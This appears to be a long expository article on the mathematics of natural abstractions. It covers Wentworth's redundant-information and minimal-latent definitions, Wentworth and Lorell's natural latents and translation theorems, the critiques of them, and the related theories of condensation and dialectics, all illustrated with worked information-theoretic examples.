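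Despite these problems, there is a simple argument that whatever survives at a distance is a function of the redundant information. If the parts are grouped into non-overlapping layers that form a chain, the limiting summary f∞ depends only on what happens arbitrarily far along the chain. Redrawing one part changes at most one layer, and the layers beyond it still determine f∞, so f∞ doesn't change. Anything that redrawing leaves unchanged should be part of what remains after all the redrawing. If this is right, the redundant information includes the summaries for every choice of layers. For the house, it would include both *The Simpsons* and the heart rates.

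Wentworth only sketched this argument, and *Natural Abstractions* warns that a full proof may not be possible. The sketch works for any finite number of redraws, but the definition involves infinitely many, so the unresolved question about limits applies here too.

Wentworth also hoped to prove that, given the redundant information, the rest of a system follows an exponential-family distribution, a class that includes the normal distribution and is easy to compute with. He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof was wrong and that there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

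### Minimal latent variables

The third definition starts with two learners that may predict the same observations but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth asked whether some latent variable is contained in all the adequate ones. If so, it would be a natural thing for a word to refer to.

A latent variable Λ (the Greek capital lambda) is adequate in this sense if the parts are independent given Λ:

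P(X1, …, Xn | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × … × P(Xn | Λ).

This condition alone is too easy to satisfy. Even a complete list of the parts satisfies it, because the list leaves nothing about them uncertain. Wentworth therefore asked for the smallest such variable, Λ*. Every other variable that makes the parts independent must also contain everything Λ* reveals about them.

Suppose two clerks in separate rooms record the same coin toss. Their records are independent given the result of the toss, so the result is a candidate for Λ*. The records are also independent given either clerk's record, because a known quantity can't be correlated with anything. Any information in Λ* must therefore be contained in each record separately. If the clerks never make mistakes, this information is the result of the toss. If they make mistakes 10% of the time, there is no fact that both clerks could work out with certainty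 from their own records alone, so Λ* would have to be empty. An empty variable leaves the records correlated, so in this case no minimal latent variable exists.

With 100 clerks, if one clerk's record goes missing, a majority vote among the other 99 will give the wrong result less than once in 10²⁰ tosses. The coin is then minimal for any practical purpose, though not by the exact definition. Wentworth and Lorell later developed natural latents, a successor definition that handles this kind of approximation, and Wentworth returned to the resampling procedure in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024).

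The argument from the two clerks extends to any number of parts. Someone who knows every part except Xi is uncertain only about Xi, so no two uncertain parts remain to be correlated. All the parts but one therefore make an adequate latent variable, whichever part is left out. Since every adequate latent variable must contain Λ*, Λ* can be worked out when any one part is missing. Resampling that part from the others doesn't change Λ*, so Λ* is a function of the redundant information. *Natural Abstractions* repeats this argument but describes it as informal.

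Wentworth also concluded that Λ* exists exactly when the redundant information makes all the parts independent. This condition often fails. Two oaks resemble each other more than an oak resembles a pine, so someone who knows only what trees have in common can still learn about one oak from another. He therefore proposed a weaker condition for systems with infinitely many parts, which requires that any finite group of parts be nearly independent of all but finitely many of the others. If each part also interacts directly with only a limited number of neighbours, he argued, all three definitions give equivalent summaries. He expected redundant information and minimal latent variables to agree even without that restriction, but had neither a proof nor a sketch of one.

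He considered this agreement one of his main pieces of mathematical evidence that he was on the right track. It would be stronger evidence if the definitions had been developed independently. He arrived at resampling after noticing that the telephone theorem required redundancy, and all three definitions pick out information that is available in several places at once, so it isn't very surprising that they give similar answers.

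They also share the limitation of measuring information without considering how hard it is to use. Suppose one mind stores the temperature of a gas and another stores an encrypted version that is practically impossible to decrypt. By these measures, the two minds have exactly the same information about the gas, though the first could do nothing with the second's variable. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and said in 2023 that the question of how minds represent abstractions had become his main project.

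### The number three

The rug, the sweater and the bottle of water are a problem for all of these definitions. Suppose the floor has ten spots, each of which may hold an object independently of the rest, and three of them do. If we redraw the contents of the bottle's spot, it may well come up empty, because the rug and the sweater carry no information about whether it held an object. Once we have redrawn every spot, the number of objects on the floor is independent of the original number. The minimal latent variable doesn't capture this number either. The spots are already independent, so the smallest variable that makes them independent contains no information.

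The number can still reach another city if someone counts the objects and texts "three" to a friend there. But this works because the person counting already has the concept, so it doesn't explain why people have it.

The redundancy might still lie across many sets of three things. Wentworth and Lorell do something like this for dogs, taking individual dogs as the parts and looking for the general properties they share. The choice of parts greatly affects what counts as redundant. The same approach works for some facts that involve the number three. Nearly all trilliums, a kind of woodland flower, have three petals, so a botanist can use the number of petals on one trillium to predict the number on the next. *Natural Abstractions* suggests that something similar might hold for the Fibonacci sequence, which appears often enough in nature to be useful for describing it.

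But what the botanist learns is a fact about trilliums. The number three applies equally well to a set made up of a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water, which have almost nothing in common. All sets of three share mathematical properties. For example, none can be split into two equal groups of whole objects. Such facts are true with probability 1, so they have zero entropy and contain no information that could be redundant. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows all of mathematics, and Wentworth listed uncertainty about logic among the extensions his theory still needed. A child who finds out with wooden blocks that three can't be divided evenly between two people can apply this to apples, but none of the three definitions counts it as something she learned.

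## Natural latents and the guarantee of translation

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who see the same stream of numbers and would give the same odds on any bet about it. Alice thinks of the numbers as independent rolls of one biased die. Bob predicts them with a large neural network that has no part labeled "die". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of mismatch between models famous. To talk to Bob about the die's bias, Alice needs to know whether anything in his network corresponds to it.

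Wentworth and Lorell answered a precise version of this question in September 2025. They asked when Alice can be sure, without knowing which latent variables Bob uses, that her latent variable is a function of his, so that the value of his determines the value of hers. For her to be sure, hers must be a natural latent, meaning it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. The theory grew out of minimal latent variables, and it also works when the conditions hold only approximately.

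### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a factory stamps a 20-digit binary serial number on every lamp it makes. The first 10 digits identify the batch, and a machine picks the last 10 at random for each lamp. Let X1 and X2 be the serial numbers of two lamps from the same batch.

Mediation is the condition that minimal latent variables also had to meet, that the parts are independent given Λ:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).

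The batch code satisfies this, because for someone who knows the code, only random digits remain. The approximate version allows an error of ε bits:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε.

(With more than two parts, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in bits of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares the true distribution with one that treats the parts as independent given Λ.)

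Redundancy means that each part alone is enough to work out Λ. For some functions f1 and f2,

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

For the lamps, both functions just read off the first 10 digits. The approximate version is

H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε.

The batch code is therefore a natural latent with zero error. Other variables satisfy only one of the conditions. The first lamp's whole serial number is a mediator, but it isn't redundant, because it includes 10 random digits that can't be determined from the second lamp. The first 5 digits of the batch code are redundant, but they aren't a mediator, because the two serial numbers still share 5 bits once those digits are known.

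The coin that two clerks record, each with a 10% chance of error, is also a mediator but not redundant, because each record leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. If there are 50 clerks in each of two rooms, and each room's records count as one part, the coin is very nearly redundant, because a majority vote in either room leaves less than a billionth of a bit of uncertainty about it.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

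Suppose Λ is a mediator between X1 and X2, and Λ′ is redundant over them, so that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). For any fixed value of Λ, X1 and X2 are independent. Then f1(X1) and f2(X2) are also independent, since each depends on only one of the parts. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities can't always be equal unless neither varies. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′, so Λ′ is a function of Λ.

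With errors, the result becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X1) + H(Λ′ | X2).

To see why, suppose someone who knows Λ reads X1 to learn about Λ′. Their remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most H(Λ′ | X1). Reading X1 reduces their uncertainty by no more than the mediation error, which is how much X1 reveals about X2 once Λ is known, plus whatever uncertainty X2 leaves about Λ′, which is at most H(Λ′ | X2).

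A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so the theorem applies to it in both directions. It is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. In the lamp example, any variable that makes the serial numbers independent must reveal the batch code, though it may reveal other things too. Anything one can read from either lamp alone, such as whether the code contains an odd number of ones, is a function of the code.

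It follows that two natural latents over the same parts determine each other. Bob might store the batch code in decimal, or with every digit flipped, but his variable carries the same information as Alice's. If the parts differ, the latents need not determine each other.

### Why only natural latents guarantee translation

If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's is a mediator, then hers is a function of his by the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice's variable is a mediator and she wants it to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses. Bob could use X1 itself, because X1 trivially makes the parts independent, so Alice's variable must be a function of X1. He could also use X2, so her variable must be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Alice's variable were the batch code plus the last digit of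 the first lamp, Bob could not recover that digit if he used the second lamp as his latent variable.

The converse assumes that Alice wants to explain all the dependence between the parts. If she wants less, redundancy is enough, and the first 5 digits of the batch code are also a function of any mediator that Bob might use. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's paper suggests applying this to a case where a person cares about a redundant variable and an AI system's latent variables mediate. The system could gather evidence about future observations, and the person could in principle estimate her variable from the system's latent variables without seeing the observations herself. But the commenter warns that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to settling. For example, video of a smiling patient doesn't establish whether she is in pain.

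The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X1 and X2, though they may disagree about everything else. They must also divide their observations into the same parts, and Bob's latent variables must together explain all the dependence between those parts. Alice's variable may then be a function of all of Bob's variables together without corresponding to any single one.

The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds because Bob can use raw data. The molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest could satisfy the mediation condition even if no one had identified the trees in it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents over which parts of the world. They also suggest, with informal arguments rather than theorems, that minds will often use natural latents internally. A system that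 must make its predictions through a narrow channel has a reason to store the smallest mediator, and one that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track redundant variables.

They hope scientists can use the guarantee too. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its concepts are natural latents over them, any later theory that predicts those parts equally well and explains all the dependence between them must contain the old concepts in some form. Their example is general relativity, which reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit. A scientist could check whether the old theory's concepts are natural latents before anyone had thought of the new theory.

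### Two batches of coin flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin whose bias (its probability of heads) is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (the majority result, if heads is 1 and tails is 0), then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are X1 and X2, the bias is Λ, and the majority result of the first batch is Λ′.

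The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The first batch determines its own majority exactly. The second batch almost determines it: if 700 of the second 1,000 flips came up heads, the first batch almost certainly had a majority of heads too. There is real doubt only when the second batch was close to even. Summing over all the possible pairs of head counts gives

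H(Λ′ | X2) ≈ 0.058 bits.

A rough estimate agrees with this. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the majority is uncertain for biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. That interval is 6% of the range, and the uncertainty within it is at most 1 bit, which gives about 0.06 bits on average.

In its simplest form, the theorem uses the same redundancy error for both parts, so it bounds the uncertainty about the majority, given the bias, at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The earlier inequality for approximate mediators has a separate term for each part. Because the first batch has no error, it gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

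A single flip provides very little evidence about the bias, so the majority would not be redundant if each flip were its own part. The bounds that Wentworth and Lorell prove also get worse as the number of parts grows, and they recommend grouping many small observations into a few large ones.

### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if you can determine some fact with certainty from each part alone, and the parts are independent given that fact. The lamps meet this requirement, but most pairs of variables don't.

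*two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the two conditions to older quantities from information theory. The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that each part determines. Wyner's common information is the least information that a mediator must carry about the parts. The mutual information lies between them, and an exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. For two clerks who never make mistakes, all three are 1 bit. If each clerk makes mistakes 10% of the time, the Gács–Körner common information is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.32 bits and Wyner's common information is 0.74 bits.

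Even a 1% error rate separates the three quantities, which become 0, 0.86 and 0.98 bits. There is then no longer an exact natural latent, as *approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) points out for noise of this size. But the coin is still a good approximate natural latent, since each record leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it.

Approximation works less well for quantities that vary continuously. In Carol's example, neither the majority result nor the exact bias is a natural latent. Her two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and given only the majority result, they still share about 2.9. The exact bias accounts for everything they share, but a thousand flips can't determine it exactly. As a compromise, Carol could divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal bands and record which one contains the first batch's proportion of heads. The second batch would leave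 about 0.4 bits of uncertainty about the band, and given the band, the batches would still share about 1 bit. Wider bands would reduce the uncertainty but increase the information the batches still share. More flips don't remove this trade-off, because larger batches give a more precise estimate of the bias but also share more detailed information about it.

Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless expect the bias of a die and the temperature of a gas to be approximate natural latents. This is reasonable if one compares the error with the amount of information the parts share. Two chunks of gas with 10²⁰ molecules each can share around 30 bits about their temperature, so an error of about a bit affects only the last decimal places of the temperature. But the error isn't close to zero, and the theorems state their bounds in bits, not as a fraction of the shared information.

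### Predictions that nearly agree

The theorems allow for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but they can fail when Alice's and Bob's predictions differ slightly, at least as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample.

A cable takes in a random million-bit message, X1, and outputs X2. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and X2 will be a perfect copy of X1. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and will output a million unrelated random bits. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. For Alice, the message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, an empty variable is a natural latent with an equally small error. Their latent variables therefore differ by a million bits. Yet their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits in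 either direction, because 50 bits of evidence would be enough to persuade either of them of the other's view. With longer messages, the gap between the latent variables can be arbitrarily large.

Alice and Bob don't nearly agree in any ordinary sense, because they would bet heavily against each other on whether the first hundred digits match, and looking at those digits would settle the bet. One commenter also questioned whether the theory should rule such cases out, since a short experimental result can rightly lead researchers to replace one way of describing the brain with another.

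The post considers using a different measure of closeness, or assuming that both agents look for natural latents in one true distribution. It also constructs a natural latent by resampling each part given the others. In the cable example, Alice and Bob would still disagree about how much this variable normally reveals, but they would agree to within about 100 bits on what each of its values implies about the message and the output. An addition from July 2024 proves a general bound for this construction, but the bound grows with the number of parts, and the post calls it mediocre.

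A reply in the discussion of the 2025 paper acknowledged that the theorems were still not robust on this point. This matters because two minds with different experiences rarely make exactly the same predictions about anything complicated.

### Latent variables that contain noise

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser redundancy condition:

I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε.

Under this condition, each part alone must reveal as much about Λ as both parts together, but neither has to determine Λ's value. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and this condition is called a stochastic natural latent. If it meets the stricter condition, it is called a deterministic natural latent.

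Suppose Alice's variable is the batch code of the lamps together with the result of a die she rolled in private. Neither serial number reveals anything about the die, so her variable is a stochastic natural latent. But Bob can't work out her roll from anything he has; he could only roll a die of his own. The March 2025 version of the paper guaranteed only that Bob's variable gives the probabilities of Alice's values, not the values themselves. Wentworth and Lorell later called their earlier treatment mediocre, mainly for this reason.

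*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) was meant to show that nothing is lost by considering only deterministic natural latents. A reader of the paper offered an example in which whether a bathroom mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples both depend on the temperature. Suppose that both change at nearly the same temperature. The temperature then explains why they go together, and either one reveals about as much about the temperature as both do, but not its value in degrees. The deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is above or below the point at which they change.

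The exact case is easy. If an exact stochastic natural latent exists, the table of possible values of X1 and X2 splits into separate blocks, with X1 and X2 independent inside each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent. In the lamp example, each batch has its own block.

The approximate case turned out to be much harder. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published what they believed was a proof. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) report that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of working through it: one step could increase the error without limit. The forum version of the September 2025 paper now carries a correction. The paper's theorems still hold because they assume the stricter redundancy condition and don't use the failed proof.

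Harwood and Gillen still thought the claim was true. They searched by computer for cases in which the best deterministic natural latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. With two-valued parts, the deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one's. Searches with three-valued parts found no larger ratio, but they couldn't prove the claim.

In August 2026, Lorell's *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* announced a new proof, produced with the help of language models and checked by Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, some deterministic natural latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Lorell didn't write out the argument in prose. A reader who had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture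 reported that the proof worked for that version too. Commenters then lowered the constant to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than about 1.95.

The size of the constant matters in practice. If a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a constant of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic one with an error of at most 17.7 bits, a bound that is useless for most purposes. A constant of 96 lowers the bound to 0.96 bits, and a constant of 2 would lower it to 0.02.

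### Equal information and unequal effort

The objection about the encrypted temperature applies to these theorems too, because they allow functions that are arbitrarily hard to compute. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) defines "determined" to mean that little or no entropy remains, and cautions that this may not imply other senses of the word.

Some functions are easy to compute but seem practically impossible to reverse. One example raises 2 to the power x, divides the result by a prime number, and returns the remainder. With the prime 11, it turns 9 into 6, because 2⁹ is 512, which is 6 more than a multiple of 11. It turns each whole number from 1 to 10 into a different number in the same range, so it only reorders them and loses no information. With a prime this small, anyone can reverse the function by listing all ten results. With a well-chosen 600-digit prime,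 and a suitable base in place of 2, a computer can calculate the remainder in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover x from it. Functions like this are called one-way permutations, though nobody has proved that any function is one-way.

If Alice's natural latent is x and Bob stores the scrambled number, his variable is also a natural latent. Alice can translate her variable into his, but Bob can't translate back, and neither can an engineer who has access only to what Bob stores.

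This objection can be partly answered if Bob needs little computation to generate an example of X1 from his latent variable, and Alice needs little to read her variable from X1. She can then ask him to generate an X1 and apply her function f1 to it. Mediation and redundancy together ensure that every X1 he could generate from the same value of his latent gives the same answer, or nearly always does in the approximate case. If x can be read directly from the observations but Bob stored it only in scrambled form, he would have to unscramble it to generate them, so he couldn't use his own variable with little computation.

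But many neural networks compute in only one direction. An image classifier turns pictures into labels and has no built-in way to turn its internal variables back into pictures. Even if Alice is right that her variable is a function of what such a network stores, she may be unable to compute that function.

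## How the division of a system into parts decides how many abstractions it has

If two minds divide a system into the same parts and make the same predictions about them, the theorems of Wentworth and Lorell guarantee that any natural latents they find carry the same information. But the theorems don't determine how to divide the system, and a different division may change the natural latent, eliminate it or replace it with several. Two invented examples show how easily this happens.

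In the first, someone tosses three fair coins, A, B and C, and three clerks each record two of the results without mistakes. Their records are X1 = (A, B), X2 = (A, C) and X3 = (B, C).

| Parts | Natural latent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | A | 1 bit |
| X1 and X3 | B | 1 bit |
| X2 and X3 | C | 1 bit |
| X1, X2 and X3 | None | – |
| X1 and the pair (X2, X3) | A and B together | 2 bits |

There is no natural latent over all three records, because it would have to be readable from each of them alone. Anything readable from both the first and second records is a fact about A, and the third record contains nothing about A. That leaves only an empty variable, which doesn't explain why any two records share a bit. In the last row, the second and third clerks have put their records in one book, which contains all three coins and so shares two with the first clerk's record.

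The older definition of a minimal latent variable does give an answer for all three records, but the answer is a single variable that combines all three coins. Each coin appears in two records, so any variable that makes the records independent has to determine how all three coins landed. The coins could therefore count as three abstractions, one or none, depending on the definition and on which records one compares.

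In the second example, M is 3 or −3 and D is 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Let X1 = M + D and X2 = M − D. The pair (X1, X2) is then (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) or (−4, −2). Each number determines the other, so X1 and X2 share 2 bits, and their natural latent is the entire state of the system. M and D describe the same state but share no information, so their natural latent is empty.

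### Whether physics supplies the parts

Chan, Lang and Jenner made this objection in 2023, using two particles that are always on the same side of some point. Describing the particles by their two positions gives redundant information, because either position reveals which side they are on. The redundancy disappears if we instead use their centre of mass and the distance between them, although this description contains just as much information. (In the second example above, M is the midpoint of the particles at X1 and X2, and D is half their separation.) Physicists often use both descriptions. The three critics thought it extremely speculative that most practical cases have one right choice of variables, and pointed out that nobody had a good theory for finding it.

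Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into parts. Physical influences pass between neighbouring places, so the natural parts are small patches of space and time. A variable that mixes the states of five distant patches makes little sense as a part, and a mind's senses wouldn't normally deliver such a mixture. People can still describe the inside of each patch in different ways, but this doesn't matter. A patch of gas shares the same information with its neighbours whether an observer records its temperature in kelvin or degrees Celsius.

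A physicist who commented on the exchange described a similar problem in quantum mechanics. Some researchers try to divide a quantum state into branches that behave like separate classical histories, by looking for facts recorded redundantly in many places. Their definitions also depend on a choice of variables, and several of the researchers have settled on using spatial locality to make that choice.

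Jenner was tentatively sceptical. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, even though the centre of mass depends on all of them. He also doubted that one can allow changes of description within small neighbourhoods while ruling out changes across larger ones, because neighbourhoods overlap. For example, one could mix the first of 100 particles with the second, then the second with the third, and so on. Each step involves only two neighbours, but after 99 steps the last variable can depend on all 100 particles.

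The same physicist's comment suggests a reason to take the centre of mass seriously. Some variables, unlike most, can be used alone to forecast their own future. If two particles of equal mass act only on each other, their midpoint moves at a constant velocity however their separation changes. A mind that wants to forecast with little computation has good reason to use the midpoint, although it isn't the state of any one place. According to another comment, Wentworth deliberately chose not to define abstractions by this kind of predictability.

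Locality rules out many strange ways of dividing a system, but it leaves open how large the patches should be. The two atoms in a hydrogen molecule, for example, are less than a billionth of a metre apart. If each atom is its own patch, their positions share information that counts as redundant. If one patch holds both atoms, that information is internal to the patch and no longer counts.

Wentworth's partial answer was to resample several variables at a time, so that information shared by only two of them disappears. Jenner replied that this doesn't obviously work for finite systems, and the example of the three clerks illustrates the problem. If we resample one record at a time, the other two always restore it, so all 3 bits survive forever. If we resample two at a time, the remaining record preserves only two of the coins, and repeatedly resampling different pairs eventually erases all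 3 bits.

Locality also helps less with concepts whose instances are in different places. If the parts are individual dogs, for example, they may live in different cities, and someone has to decide whether a collar counts as part of the dog before calculating anything.

### Near and far

The choice of scale raises much the same problem. A definition that keeps only what survives at an infinite distance leaves out the gear's rotation. Distance in time has the same effect, since hardly anything people have concepts for will still matter at the heat death of the universe.

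Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a long line of clerks records the results, each copying the previous clerk's record. Each clerk has a 10% chance of miscopying the first coin but only a one-in-a-million chance of miscopying the second. The first clerk's record contains about 1.53 bits of information about the original tosses. The twentieth clerk's contains 1.00 bits, nearly all of it about the second coin, and the thousandth clerk's still contains 0.99. By the ten-millionth clerk, almost no information is left. Under a theory that considers only the infinite limit, neither coin is an abstraction, even though the second coin is the obvious summary for hundreds of clerks after the twentieth.

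Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for plateaus of this kind, where the amount of surviving information stays nearly constant over a wide range of distances. A plateau would give a natural place to stop. They left open whether the world's levels are clearly separate or blend smoothly into one another. If the clerks copied 100 coins, each slightly easier to copy than the last, the information would decline steadily. The number of coins in the summary would then depend on where in the line one looked.

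### Condensation

So far, each choice of parts has given at most one natural latent. Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, *Condensation* (2025), instead assigns a separate latent variable to every group of parts. Gillen and Chiang explain the theory and work out how it relates to Wentworth's in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026).

Write Λ_G for the latent variable that belongs to a group G. Three parts form seven groups (three single parts, three pairs and one triple), so there are seven latent variables, though many of them are usually empty. Each part must be exactly recoverable from the variables of the groups it belongs to. To score such a model, pick some set of parts Q to ask about, and read every latent variable whose group includes at least one of them. The score is the amount of information one has to read:

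score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_G | the variables of all larger groups that contain G),

where the sum runs over every group G that overlaps Q. The score can't be lower than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the parts in Q. If it equals that entropy for every possible Q, the model is a perfect condensation.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, illustrates the score with three words. A fair coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools, and each word is then one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If a model stores each word separately, a question about the first two words requires 4 bits, because the topic is stored with both. If the model stores the topic once, in the variable for all three words, the same question requires the minimum of 3 bits. The score also depends on which group of words the topic is stored under. If it is stored under only the second and third words,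 the question requires 4 bits again, because the first word needs its own copy of the topic.

To apply the definition to the three clerks, we can assign coin A to the group of the first two records, B to the first and third, and C to the second and third, and leave the other four variables empty. Each record can then be rebuilt from two of the coins. Answering a question about one record means reading two coins, or 2 bits. Answering a question about two or all three records means reading every coin, or 3 bits. These totals equal the joint entropies of the records in question, so the model is a perfect condensation with three separate abstractions.

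Gillen and Chiang report two of Eisenstat's theorems about when this is possible and what it guarantees. A perfect condensation exists only if each latent variable can be worked out from any single part in its group and the variables satisfy certain independence conditions. The correspondence theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same parts. For each group, the group's variable and the variables of all larger groups containing it, taken together, determine the matching collection in the other condensation, and vice versa. In the clerks' case, the variable for all three records has to be empty, because no fact about the coins appears in every record. Any other perfect condensation must therefore also assign the result of A, perhaps in a different code, to the first two records.

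The guarantee covers the collection of variables as a whole, not each variable. One model may store a fact about all three parts only in the variable for all three, while another may also store it in the variable for two of the parts. This repetition doesn't worsen the score, because the score counts only what each variable adds to the variables above it.

Gillen and Chiang show that each theory's variables can be converted into the other's. From a condensation, one can build a weak natural latent over any set of parts by collecting all the variables that contribute to more than one of them. "Weak" means that the latent can be recovered when any one part is missing, though perhaps not from a single part. In the clerks example, this latent consists of all three coins. An ordinary natural latent requires that nearly everything shared by some of the parts is shared by all of them. Any two of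 the clerks' records meet this requirement, but all three together don't. In the other direction, one can turn a natural latent into a condensation by assigning it to the group of all the parts and each part to itself.

Condensation thus gives a definite number of abstractions for the three clerks' records, but it doesn't solve the problem of choosing the parts. In the second example, a perfect condensation of X1 and X2 has one shared 2-bit variable, while a perfect condensation of M and D has two private 1-bit variables and nothing shared. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, says that natural latents and condensation both start from the assumption that two agents' models already correspond on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Both theories are attempts to show, from that assumption, that the agents will also share more abstract concepts.

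Kirchner's experiment shows how much the choice of parts can matter. Kirchner extracted candidate concepts from small language models and scored them, using positions in a piece of text as the parts. For eight-word openings of children's stories, some methods found concepts that lowered the score. One was the phrase "once upon a time there was a", which nearly always occupies the first seven positions. For random windows of text from the web, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing each word separately. Kirchner explains that such text probably does contain shared concepts, but they aren't tied to the fifth or ninth position in an arbitrary window. Grammatical phrases might be better parts. Kirchner did not test whether two models with good scores agree on their concepts, which is the theory's main claim.

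### Approximate correspondence and middle scales

Perfect condensations are rare, for the same reason that exact natural latents are. When the scores are only close to the minimum, information may leak from one variable into its neighbours. Eisenstat's more general theorem for this case bounds how much uncertainty remains about one model's variable after knowing a suitable, usually somewhat larger, collection of the other model's variables.

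His follow-up post, *Research directions in condensation* (2026), describes conditions under which the match should be closer. Suppose there are many dice with unknown biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. The biases are the latent variables, and a scientist can estimate them if each die contributes to many observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones. If two dice always appear together, their biases belong to the same group of parts, and condensation treats them as a single latent variable. The number of abstractions therefore depends partly on which observations someone has made.

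Eisenstat calls a model well separated if the groups of observations behind its variables differ enough. If two good models are both well separated, each variable in one should match a single variable in the other. If only one is well separated, each of its variables should match a set of variables in the other. If neither is, a small number of variables in either model should still determine each variable in the other. The post describes these results informally, without proofs.

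Pictures of ordinary objects may be too complicated for a one-to-one match. Suppose the parts are the colours of points in a picture of a tree, with one latent variable for the tree's overall shape and others for its branches. The overall shape counts as separate from a branch if we can work out that shape from points elsewhere on the tree. This is easy if the branch is a twig, but may be impossible if it makes up half of the tree.

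A random walk gives an exact example of the problem. Suppose a walker takes 1,000 steps, each one metre left or right at random, and the parts of the system are her positions after each step. One person summarises the walk by her position at step 500, then at steps 250 and 750, and so on. Another starts with step 400, then adds steps 700, 550 and 475. The position at step 500 can be estimated from the second person's first two numbers with a typical error of about 8 metres. The third number reduces the error to about 6 metres and the fourth to about 4. Both choices are reasonable, and each person can approximately reconstruct the other's numbers from a few of their own. But no single number in the second person's summary is "the same" as the position at step 500.

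Eisenstat also mentions the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each tend to point the same way as their neighbours. Near a critical temperature, the grid forms large regions of aligned magnets. These contain smaller islands of the same shapes, which contain smaller islands still. No scale stands out, so there is no obvious level at which to count the regions. Physicists have several ways of averaging over such a grid, and Eisenstat wants to know what his theorem implies about how the resulting variables relate.

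### Concepts that compete for experience

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) drops the assumption that someone has already chosen the parts. It treats all of an agent's experience as one long string of bits and looks for good ways to break that string into concepts. It has no probability distribution over possible experiences, so it measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very small K, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million bits.

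Suppose an agent breaks its experience I into two concepts, P1 and P2. Hu requires that any two of these three strings be enough to recover the third, apart from an error that grows only logarithmically. The cost of the split is its excess information:

Δ = K(P1) + K(P2) − K(I).

This is close to zero if the two concepts don't repeat each other and add nothing that wasn't in the experience, and large if they store the same thing twice. Hu mentions the ancient Greeks, who for a time had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before realising that both were Venus. An astronomer who keeps two accounts has to describe one orbit twice, so merging them shortens the total description.

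New experience arrives in patches, and in the simplest case each patch goes to the concept that gives it the shorter description. If describing a patch takes 900 bits for someone who already has P1 but only 400 for someone who has P2, the patch goes to P2. Concepts grow, shrink, split and merge as patches are assigned. No computer can calculate K exactly, so in practice it is estimated with a compression program or language model, and a better compressor may later assign the patch to a different concept. Two agents with the same experience but different amounts of computing power could therefore end up with different concepts.

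The definition ignores logarithmic differences, so it isn't useful for three single coin tosses, but it does apply if the clerks record a million tosses of each coin. The whole experience then has a K of about 3 million bits. Splitting it into the first two clerks' records gives an excess of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 million bits, because both records contain A. Splitting it into A, B and C gives no excess, but neither does splitting it into C and everything else. There is also no excess if A is replaced with a list of the tosses on which A and B matched, since that list and B are enough to recover A. The measure penalises the clerks' records for overlapping, but it doesn't identify the three coins as the right concepts.

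Competition doesn't settle the matter either. The results of A are equally hard to describe whether someone knows B or C, so they don't belong to either concept.

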